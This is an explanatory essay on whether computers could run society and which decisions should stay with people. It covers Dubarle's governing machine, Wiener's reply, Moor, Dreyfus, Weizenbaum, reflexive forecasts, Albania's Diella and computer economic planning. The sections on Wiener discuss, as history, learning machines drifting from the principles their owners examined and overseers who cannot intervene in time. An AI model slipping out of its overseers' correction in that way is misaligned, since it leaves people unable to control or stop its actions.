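# Could computers run society, and which decisions should stay with people?

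## What was being asked: whether computers can decide, and whether they should

Between 1948 and the early 1980s, scientists, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether computers could govern a society, or at least take over large parts of its administration, such as planning production, sentencing offenders or directing armies. Alongside this ran a second argument, about which decisions people ought to keep even if a machine could make them. Much of the quarrelling came from people who read an answer to one question as an answer to the other. The main figures entered the dispute in this order:

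- 1948: Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine: a state apparatus that would gather data, predict how people will behave and select policy.
- 1950: Wiener answered him in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.
- 1957: Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, announced that thinking machines already existed.
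- 1972: The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a book-length argument that the research programme had nearly run its course.
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and the author of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. John McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, attacked the book in a review, and Weizenbaum replied that April.
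- 1979: The philosopher James Moor put the second question in the title of a paper.

### What "in principle" means

People on every side spoke of what computers could do "in principle", and the phrase rests on mathematics from the 1930s. An effective procedure is a finite set of exact rules that someone can follow step by step without using judgement. Long division is one, and so is a method for alphabetising a list of names. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that only follows such rules. It reads a symbol on a tape, and a table of instructions fixes what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing also showed that one device of this kind, the universal machine, can imitate any other whose instructions are on its tape. A digital computer is a universal machine with limited memory, which is why the same hardware can run a payroll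 and play chess.

Church's thesis, named after the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that an effective procedure can compute a function exactly when a Turing machine can. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "effective procedure" is an informal idea and a Turing machine is a formal one. Logicians accept it largely because their different attempts to make the informal idea precise all led to the same set of functions.

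A task that a computer can do "in principle" may need far too much time or memory in practice. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a well-known program for playing checkers (draughts), estimated that following every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move. At three choices per nanosecond, that would take 10^21 centuries. Church's thesis also applies only to tasks that somebody can state as exact rules, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether sentencing an offender or setting a budget is such a task.

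Mathematics does show that there are some tasks no computer can do. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D runs for ever. If H outputs "no", D stops. Now suppose the programmer runs D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "no", which was wrong; if D runs for ever, H must have output "yes", which was also wrong. So no such H can exist.

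The theorem that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will halt gives no reason to prefer people to computers, because people seem to have the same limit. Moor (1979) argues this in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, adding that a computer judging whether complicated programs halt would make mistakes but would probably still do better than a person. The theorem concerns Turing machines, so it doesn't prove that people are limited in this way, but nobody has produced a person who can settle every case. For a court or a ministry, the comparison that matters is between the computer and the people who now do the work.

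### Whether computers decide at all

The argument would end early if computers did not make decisions at all, and some objectors say that a computer settles things only as a tossed coin does. Moor replied by separating two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a selection by any means, as when someone picks a card during a trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action, weighing them, and choosing on that basis. The objector accepts that computers make decisions in the narrow sense but denies that they do so in the broad sense.

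Samuel's checkers program is Moor's counterexample. Since the program could not search the whole game, it looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. The score was a polynomial, which in its simplest form looks like this:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p measures a feature of the board, and each w is the weight given to that feature. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the weights and swapped features in and out. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion, though Moor noted that one win is a thin record. Unlike a coin, the program identifies its available moves, evaluates them, and selects one based on that evaluation. A person could use the same polynomial, only more slowly, so it doesn't matter that a person would not.

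A decision need not be conscious at the time it is made. Moor pointed out that people choose their clothes without knowing why, and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. His examples do not quite show that something which is never conscious can decide, since they all involve people who are otherwise conscious. But this matters little for government. If a program's selection determines who gets a loan or where the police go, the effects are the same whether or not philosophers call it a decision.

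A third objection is that people decide and merely use computers to do it. Moor responded by distinguishing the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters "use" the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can give power to a computer in the same way, and when they do, they give it control. The distinction is useful beyond this objection because a program may have no authority even if it is competent, or a great deal of authority even if it isn't.

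### The dispute over capability

Simon and Newell (1958) gave the boldest answer to the question of how able computers could become. *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published in 1958, is the text of their address to a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They began by admitting that operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like production and transport, had reached little of management. It dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve by known methods. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. The important variables may be words, as in drafting a sick-leave policy, or the goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of a school system. Often no workable method of calculation exists. Operations research had therefore helped factory managers more than boards of directors.

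They then claimed that this barrier was being overcome with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution without guaranteeing one. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that used such rules to discover proofs in logic, and they took this as evidence that computers could show intuition and learning too. They warned that successful examples were still "very few", but declared that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" such machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. If they were right, computers would be able to do the work of a cabinet too, since its problems are ill-structured in the same way.

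They also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out.

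Dreyfus thought that the delay had a deeper cause than slow hardware. He granted that a computer can reproduce anything people can formalise, but argued that everyday intelligence resists formalising because what counts as a relevant fact depends on the situation. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is a man betting on a horse race who reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died. He knows the jockey takes such things hard, so for once he bets against the form. A computer would store this fact alongside the news that the jockey's second cousin had become a dogcatcher, and would have to work out the likely consequences of each before it could ignore either. Any rules for relevance that a programmer supplied would vary with the context. A knife, for example, means different things at a dinner table, in an operating theatre and in a fight. But the computer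 can recognise the context only by applying a further rule, and which rule applies depends on a wider context, and so on without end. People escape this regress, Dreyfus held, because they have bodies and needs and so are always in some situation already. He concluded that significant further progress was "extremely unlikely".

Moor agreed with Dreyfus that people grasp a situation as a whole, without noticing any analysis, but he rejected Dreyfus's conclusion. He argued that the unnoticed processes underneath may still be computable, since what looks lawless at one level can be lawful at another. Dreyfus had anticipated this reply. He wrote that there was no evidence for such hidden rule-following, and that to assume it was to assume the thing in dispute. The two men therefore disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. Moor thought that how well a computer can do a given activity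 is an empirical question that people can gather evidence about, and that for most activities the answer was still unknown. He cited DENDRAL, a program that matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules from laboratory data, but was a novice or worse at most other chemistry. Such an uneven record doesn't support either a general promise about what computers can do or a general prohibition on using them.

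Computers have since gone far past what Dreyfus thought likely. He classed translation between natural languages, which requires understanding words in their context of use, among the tasks digital computers could not do at all. Language models now routinely translate between languages and converse in ordinary English. Programs have also learned to bluff, and Conversable Economist notes that one beat a table of five top-level players at no-limit poker.

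Dreyfus's regress argument has held up better than his forecast. He aimed it at programs that start with an adult's knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and he left open whether a machine could begin like a child and learn. Today's language models do learn, from enormous numbers of examples. But he also held that a machine would need a body to use ordinary language, and that now looks wrong, unless "use" means more than holding a conversation. Of the three positions, Moor's refusal to settle the matter by reasoning alone has held up best.

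### Weizenbaum's concession

Weizenbaum was the fiercest critic of computer decisions, but he did not side with Dreyfus. McCarthy thought he did, and listed as the first main point of Weizenbaum's book that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum answered by quoting page 210 of the book: "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. He had also written that it would be wrong to argue that computers cannot do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it.

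He did claim that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to certain human affairs. He based this on socialisation, by which he meant gaining knowledge through experience of the world. A computer does not grow up as a child does, so what it learns will differ, however much it learns. The preface to *Human-like Computers* objects that he found the difference too obvious to explain, and he did call even asking the question ludicrous. McCarthy offered a counterexample: people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently, yet their view of it is surprisingly like everyone else's. This is a fair reply to the claim that different experience must produce an alien mind, but it is weaker evidence about computers, because a deaf and blind person still has a human body, human needs and usually a family.

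Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but that "they ought not be given such tasks". In the same passage, which David Berry quotes in his essay *The Limits of Computation*, he said that computers might even reach correct decisions in some cases, but on bases that no human being should accept. The computer scientist Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Another review from the time, RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, gave much the same account of its purpose.

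Weizenbaum's case is about whether computers ought to decide, not whether they can, so better computers do not refute it. His objection would stand even if a program outperformed every judge in the country. But "alien" is partly a factual description, and if people could examine and endorse the bases of a computer's decisions, he would need another reason to reject them. Someone who disagrees with him would also have to argue that a computer should have the power to decide, because showing that it is able to is not enough.

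Each proposal for handing some part of society to computers therefore has to answer four questions.

1. Is it feasible? Someone must be able to turn the task into a program, supply the facts it needs and get an answer in time. Samuel's 10^21 centuries are a reminder that a procedure can exist on paper and be useless.
2. Is it competent? This means competent in comparison with the people who do the work now, and on evidence, which for Moor means a record of decisions or the reasons offered for them. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had "decided" on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.
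3. Who answers for it? "One cannot sue a computer", as Moor put it. Weizenbaum had warned in 1972, in another passage that appears in *The Limits of Computation*, that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis on which to challenge it.
4. What does delegation do to people? A computer could pass the other three tests and still do damage here. Weizenbaum compared the danger to what happens to many surgeons, who spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, themselves included.

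## The governing machine: Dubarle's proposal and Wiener's answer

Dubarle, a theologian with a strong interest in logic, published the earliest of these proposals in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner…" ("Towards the governing machine"). He worked out what the machine would have to do, where it would run into trouble, and what kind of society would let it succeed, but he neither recommended it nor ruled it out. As Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, Wiener's *Cybernetics* had then been on sale for two months, and there was almost nothing in the world that deserved to be called a computer, and certainly nothing in France.

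English readers mostly know the article from the long extract in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which mistranslates points that matter to the argument. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a French pamphlet against government by computer, reprints the original.

### How the machine would work

Dubarle began with machines that people had already built or might soon build: devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque centre, and another to play chess better than an average player. All of them, he wrote, collect data and work methodically on a set problem until they reach a solution, and some carry the solution out. Their output can therefore be a decision as well as knowledge. On this view, a machine for governing a country differs from a machine for handling postal cheques mainly in size.

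Dubarle's machine would first gather information about collective behaviour that shows some statistical regularity, such as production, markets and movements of opinion. It would then work out how the situation was most likely to develop, given the average psychology of the population and the measures the government could take at that moment. The English version turns these "measures" into measurable quantities, which obscures the fact that the machine compares policies. For example, the machine would estimate what people would probably do if the government raised a tax and if it didn't.

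Human affairs don't have exact values, so the machine would have to reason in probabilities and its estimates could only be probable, whereas the calculating machines of 1948 followed exact, deterministic schemes. (The English is ambiguous here and could easily be read as saying that calculating machines already reasoned in probabilities.) Dubarle's evidence that a machine could do this was the anti-aircraft predictor, a kind of device that Wiener had worked on during the war. A gunner has to aim at the place where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The predictor calculates the most probable position from the type of aircraft, its recent course and the fact that the pilot knows he is under fire. It uses statistics about how such aircraft move and doesn't need any insight into the particular pilot.

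The comparison with predicting an aircraft's course makes the governing machine's task look easier than it is. An aircraft can't turn on the spot, so its course over the last few seconds is a good guide to the next few. The pilot also never sees the prediction. But when a government announces a coming sugar shortage, the people whose shopping it was trying to predict hear the forecast and may change what they buy.

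After making its predictions, the machine would choose what to do. Dubarle thought chess machines showed that a machine could find the most favourable decision, at least within limits, because government resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense. In such a game, several players each choose a course of action, and what each one gets depends on what all of them choose. He added that the game of government has incomplete rules, many players and a lot of data. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player on every particular level ("best-informed" in the English) and the only supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions. The state could then force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, just by playing the game and without violence from outside it.

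A state that knew a manufacturer's stock, his debts and his customers' likely orders could control him without arresting him. It could set prices and credit so that he would lose money on every plan except the one it wanted him to follow.

But the state in this example wins because of its control over credit and prices as well as its knowledge. A skilled player in a weak position can still lose. With more than two players, the others can combine, and von Neumann's theory then usually allows many outcomes instead of one. Chess programs also support the argument less than Dubarle supposed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that von Neumann's theory had no very close relation to the way game-playing machines work. The theory suits noughts and crosses, where a player can go through every possibility. Programs for chess and checkers rely on incomplete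 evaluations, as good human players do, and Wiener thought that war and business competition lack a complete theory too. So a machine may be better at politics than a minister and still fall far short of the mastery that would leave everyone else to choose between ruin and obedience.

### What stood in the way

Dubarle didn't expect the machine soon, "perhaps fortunately". He briefly mentioned the volume of information it would have to collect and process quickly, which he called a very serious problem. Economists debating central planning discussed this problem at greater length. Dubarle worried more about whether the machine's forecasts would be stable. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of human affairs change during play, partly because the game itself produces new facts and partly because the players react to each result. These changes can be extremely fast. He thought this might make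 the mechanical handling of human situations "radically" fruitless.

His example was the American presidential election that November, when the Gallup poll predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, but Truman won. It isn't a very good example. The inquiry that followed blamed faulty sampling and a late swing to Truman, which the pollsters had missed because they stopped interviewing too early. The swing shows that voters changed their minds, but not that the forecast caused them to.

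As far as Dubarle could judge, the forecasts would be stable under only two conditions. Either most players are sufficiently unaware of what is going on, and the players who do know exploit this and perhaps organise ways to keep the public unaware; or people are sufficiently willing to leave decisions to one or a few leaders, who are given arbitrary privileges to keep the game stable. He found both prospects grim. It seemed to him that the century could lead either to endless turbulence or to a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state look like a pleasant joke. He saw a risk of a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He ended by suggesting that the cybernetics teams add a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

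Less than two years later, Dubarle was calmer. Triclot describes an article of September 1950 in the review *Esprit*, in which Dubarle wrote that the resources for an effective scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot also suggests why a Frenchman imagined the computer as an administrator. The main French computer project, under Louis Couffignal, copied the organisation of an office full of human calculators, and Dubarle probably knew Couffignal's articles. He seems to have missed the idea of the universal machine altogether.

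### Can a published forecast come true?

A reflexive prediction is a forecast that changes the behaviour it forecasts. The worry about such forecasts is older than computers. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts necessarily fail because people respond to them. If he was right, no government that published its forecasts could overcome Dubarle's second obstacle.

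In 1954 two papers showed that the argument fails. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices. Simon's paper dealt with elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the favourite (a bandwagon effect) or towards the weaker candidate (an underdog effect).

Suppose that candidate A would get 54% of the vote if everyone expected a tie, and that the underdog effect costs her a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Write p for the published forecast and r(p) for the share she then receives:

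r(p) = 0.54 − 0.2(p − 0.5)

If the pollster publishes 0.54, some of her supporters relax or defect and she gets 0.532, so publishing the forecast made it wrong. But he can allow for the reaction by looking for a forecast that equals the result it produces. Setting r(p) = p gives 1.2p = 0.64, so p is about 0.533, which is the share she gets if he publishes it.

Such a number exists whenever r is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so the result can't be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. Because the result doesn't jump as p goes from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some value of p, called a fixed point. For many quantities at once, such as all the prices in an economy, a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer shows that a fixed point exists, and both papers relied on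 it.

Without continuity, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose A receives 0.54 of the vote if the published forecast is 0.5 or lower, but 0.48 if it is higher, because a forecast of victory makes a block of her supporters stay at home. Then no published forecast can be correct, since any forecast up to 0.5 is too low and any forecast above 0.5 is too high.

How often society jumps like this is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the criticism that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 results rarely apply. The criticism seems too strong for a large electorate, because if voters each react abruptly but at different points, their combined reaction is fairly smooth. It is more convincing when a few large actors decide, such as a party that drops its candidate once the forecast falls below some threshold.

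Even when voters react smoothly to a forecast, a pollster may be unable in practice to find the correct one. In the first example, a pollster who knew nothing about r could keep publishing the latest result (0.54, then 0.532, then 0.5336, then 0.5333) and get closer to the correct forecast each time. Suppose instead that A's share falls in a straight line from 0.54 to 0.48 as the forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.51. A correct forecast exists, at about 0.506, but if he misses it by 0.1 percentage points, the result moves 0.6 points in the opposite direction. If he keeps publishing the latest result, his forecasts end up alternating between 0.54 and 0.48 forever.

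To find the right number directly, the forecaster has to know r. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this means knowing every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that a correct forecast might exist without any forecaster ever getting to know it. The machine's supposed advantage was that it collected everything, but more data would not necessarily help. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a market economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

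Even accurate forecasts would not be enough for a government. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When trackers all believe a forecast, publishing it can make it come true even if it would have been false had it been kept private. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which drops the smoothness assumptions of earlier work, proves that forecasts can match the outcomes on average in every group of cases and still have the largest possible errors. Suppose each bank in a group has exactly the chance of failing that the government announces. If the government announces 50%, half of them fail and the forecast is right on average, although nobody could have said which ones would fail. If it announces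 0%, none fail and the forecast is also right. Accuracy therefore can't settle which forecast to publish, and someone has to decide whether they want the banks to survive.

Dubarle was wrong to think that stability required either an unaware public or a deferential one, because a government can in principle publish a forecast that already allows for the public's reaction. But the 1954 results hold for a given reaction, and Dubarle's complaint was that the reaction changes as the game goes on. A government would have to keep re-estimating r, including how far people believed it, while its own past forecasts and policies were changing r. This difficulty is practical and may be slight for an election poll, but nobody has shown how to overcome it for a machine covering "the whole system of political decisions", as Dubarle put it.

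### Wiener's answer

Wiener thought that Dubarle had seen a real danger but slightly misidentified it. The danger, in Wiener's view, was that one person or a bloc of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might not even need the machines if they adopted political techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if they had been designed mechanically. Wiener didn't fear that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of the independent, purposeful behaviour of a human being.

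Wiener took some comfort from the fact that machines could not yet handle the enormous range of human variation. He wrote that they could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had disappeared. This seems too optimistic. An insurance company can predict its total claims even though its customers differ, and Dubarle's machine was also meant to work on averages.

Wiener had a stronger case when he pointed out that both sides in the Cold War already had a kind of governing machine, made up of groups of men who set policy by the theory of games. Each side assumed that the other would play its best move. Wiener believed that the Russians had improved on the theory by also considering how easily the players tire.

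Such people had plenty of "know-how", the knowledge of how to accomplish a purpose, but America lacked "know-what", by which people decide what their purposes should be. Wiener illustrated the difference with a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. Wiener found this attitude admirable in a schoolboy but worrying in someone on whom the country's future depended. The French administrator Lucien Kalfon made a similar point about computerised files in a 1980 newspaper column, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's article. He argued that governing machines make their owners more effective without making them more thoughtful or wiser.

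Wiener warned that people who lack know-what will accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. He used two stories to show two ways this goes wrong. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a magic paw for a sum of money, and a man from the factory brings him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death. A decision-making machine that cannot learn follows instructions just as literally, whether or not people meant them. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a bottle and releases a djinnee who has sworn to kill him. Wiener compared the djinnee to a machine that learns, which decides on the basis of what it has learned and need not make decisions that people would have made or would accept.

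Wiener advised examining the laws that govern a machine's actions before letting it decide anything about human conduct, and making sure that it would act on acceptable principles. This is good advice for a machine that doesn't learn, which he compared to the monkey's paw. It works less well for the djinnee, a machine that goes on learning, because it can stop following the principles its owners examined. People who hand a decision to either kind of machine remain responsible for it.

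An argument in the same chapter suggests that keeping people in charge may not solve the problem. Wiener wrote that bureaus, armies, large laboratories and corporations are also machines if they use people as cogs and levers instead of as responsible human beings, even though their parts are flesh and blood. A ministry in which each official applies a rule and nobody asks what the rule is for can grant wishes as disastrously as the monkey's paw. A human signature on a decision therefore doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement.

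### The quarrel with Arthur Samuel

When Wiener returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in May 1960, he was less sure that machines were helpless by themselves. He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and against the conclusion that people will therefore always be able to step in. "Machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", he wrote. His main evidence was the checkers programs that learned from experience. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

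Much of Wiener's argument is about speed. Given enough time, people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but the understanding is useless if it comes after the damage. An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but can't stand up because he no longer gets signals from them about his position. He also described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

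Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but complete cleverness and complete obedience don't go together.

Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the coverage of the time treated Wiener as a better-educated version of Samuel Butler,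 the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines conquering mankind.

Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but this doesn't answer Wiener's warning, which was about what people can foresee. Samuel wrote the rules by which his checkers program adjusted its weights, so in that sense everything in it came from him. He still couldn't have listed the weights it would arrive at, and he lost to it. Wiener expected trouble from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". Samuel's account of machines makes it easier to believe that the bottle factory could ruin its owner just by following his instructions, with no will of its own.

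The comparison with slavery is less convincing. A slave resists because he has purposes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program had any. If all of a machine's purposes derive from people, as Samuel held, then the remedy is to specify them better and test the results. That is hard, but it is different from controlling a captive who resists. It also leaves responsibility with the people who wrote the specification, as Wiener wanted. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", a description to which Samuel would have had little reason to object.

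But Samuel did not soften. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and regretted that Wiener, who died in 1964, hadn't lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". His evidence was that computers had made a very large positive contribution to human progress. But he also said their main use so far had been storing and processing information, so the seventeen years since Wiener's death were a poor test of what happens when people hand over decisions.

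### Albania's AI "minister"

One government has since claimed to have appointed a machine as a minister. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional dress, as the minister who would take charge of public procurement and rid it of corruption. Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The national information agency, AKSHI, had developed it with Microsoft.

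Despite Diella's title, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so in Moor's terms he kept the power to decide, whatever ability the software had. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass to Diella step by step. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent someone from manipulating the system. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. In a scripted video address to parliament a week later, the avatar replied that the constitution refers to institutions that serve the people and does not mention flesh or blood.

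Diella fits Wiener's account much better than Dubarle's. Prime Minister Rama chose its purpose, an agency under his government ran the software, and calling it a "minister" encouraged the public to think that nobody in particular was deciding. It bears almost no resemblance to Dubarle's machine, since it did not forecast how Albanians would behave or work out the state's best move against them. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an assistant for each member of parliament from his party.

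In December 2025, AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, and there was no suggestion that Diella had awarded any of them. But the case points to a weakness in the plan, because a program can score every bid impartially and still pick the wrong winner if an official has written the specification to suit one company.

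## Running an economy by computer: Lange, Hayek, the Soviet network and Chile's Cybersyn

Planning an economy is a narrower job than the one Dubarle imagined for his governing machine, and economists had been arguing about it since 1920. That year the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan production rationally. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a bridge would cost less to build in steel or in concrete.

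In 1936 and 1937, the Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would start with any prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Lange was replying to Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who, in his account, held that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that determine the right prices.

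Thirty years later, Lange thought computers had made his own scheme look old-fashioned. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second".

### What the computer would calculate

Lange regarded the market as a computer, and as one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations. A shortage pushes up the price, and the higher price reduces the shortage. But this process is slow and can overshoot. If pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs, which all reach the market together, so the price collapses and the farmers stop breeding them. A computer can work through the same trial prices without farmers having to act on them. It also avoids a side effect that worried Lange, since every trial price in a real market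 makes some people richer and others poorer.

Lange was too confident when he wrote that the computer's trials would settle on an answer "by its very construction". In 1960, the American economist Herbert Scarf had already described simple economies in which repeatedly raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering those of plentiful ones makes prices cycle forever. A computer that followed this rule would cycle too, however fast it ran. Such cases need a different method, and Scarf later supplied one.

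Lange wanted to keep a role for the market because some economic processes involve so many goods, and such complicated equations, that no computer can handle them, or a computer that could would cost too much to build. Socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops, and he saw no point in replacing that arrangement. A computer could forecast what people would buy, but their actual purchases would have to confirm the forecast.

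Lange had more hope for computers in long-term investment, where he thought markets did badly. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, people did not want television sets until there was a television industry. Planners could instead calculate "shadow prices" for future years, which measure how much one more unit of a scarce resource would add to the plan's goal. But someone has to choose the goal first, such as the largest possible growth in national income over ten years. The computer could add to the planners' know-how, but choosing the goal would still require what Wiener called "know-what".

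Planners can calculate quantities as well as prices. The Russian-born American economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which is simpler than Lange's equations because it leaves out prices and assumes that each industry always uses the same inputs per unit of output. A plan for two industries is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that making a unit of steel uses 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of coal, while mining a unit of coal uses 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of coal. The rest of the economy needs 60 units of steel and 30 of coal. How much should each industry produce?

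Write x for the total outputs, A for the table of recipes and d for what the rest of society wants. The plan has to satisfy

x = Ax + d

because total output must cover what the industries use up as well as what everyone else wants. With A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and d = (60, 30), this gives two equations:

steel: x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 60

coal: x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 30

The solution is x = (105, 80). Of the 105 units of steel, the steelworks use 21 and the mines use 24, which leaves 60. Of the 80 units of coal, the steelworks burn 42 and the mines burn 8, which leaves 30.

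A planner can also calculate the required output in rounds. Producing the 60 units of steel and 30 of coal that people want uses up 21 units of steel and 27 of coal. Producing those uses up another 12.3 and 11.1, and so on, with each round about half the size of the one before. The totals approach 105 units of steel and 80 of coal. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) explains that the rounds always add up to a finite total if a number called the spectral radius of A is below 1. In this example it is 0.5.

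This method works for very large plans. With a million products, each made directly from a hundred others, one round takes a hundred million multiplications. If each round adds half as much as the one before, thirty rounds bring the remaining error down to about a billionth, and the calculation takes an ordinary laptop a few seconds. Defenders of planning have long argued that computers can handle millions of planning equations, as Cockshott and Cottrell do in *Against Hayek* (2007). According to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. Choosing the best plan among many possible recipes and goals is harder than balancing one plan, but that too has become far easier since Lange's day.

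Now suppose the steelworks manager exaggerated his plant's need for coal, reporting 0.4 units for each unit of steel when it really uses 0.3. The right plan is (100, 66.7). The computer solves the equations exactly and still produces (105, 80), so the miners dig a fifth more coal than anyone needs. Nothing looks wrong at headquarters, because consumers get all the steel and coal that the plan promised them. The steelworks receives 42 units of coal, burns 31.5 and keeps 10.5 in its yard.

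The manager may have good reason to exaggerate. If the true figure were 0.4 and he reported 0.3, the economy would be 10 units short of coal, and his furnaces might go cold.

### What planners can't know

Hayek had already shifted the argument from solving the equations to obtaining the data they require. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that if one person had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the data are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". They exist as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge scattered among different people. Economists now call this dispersed knowledge.

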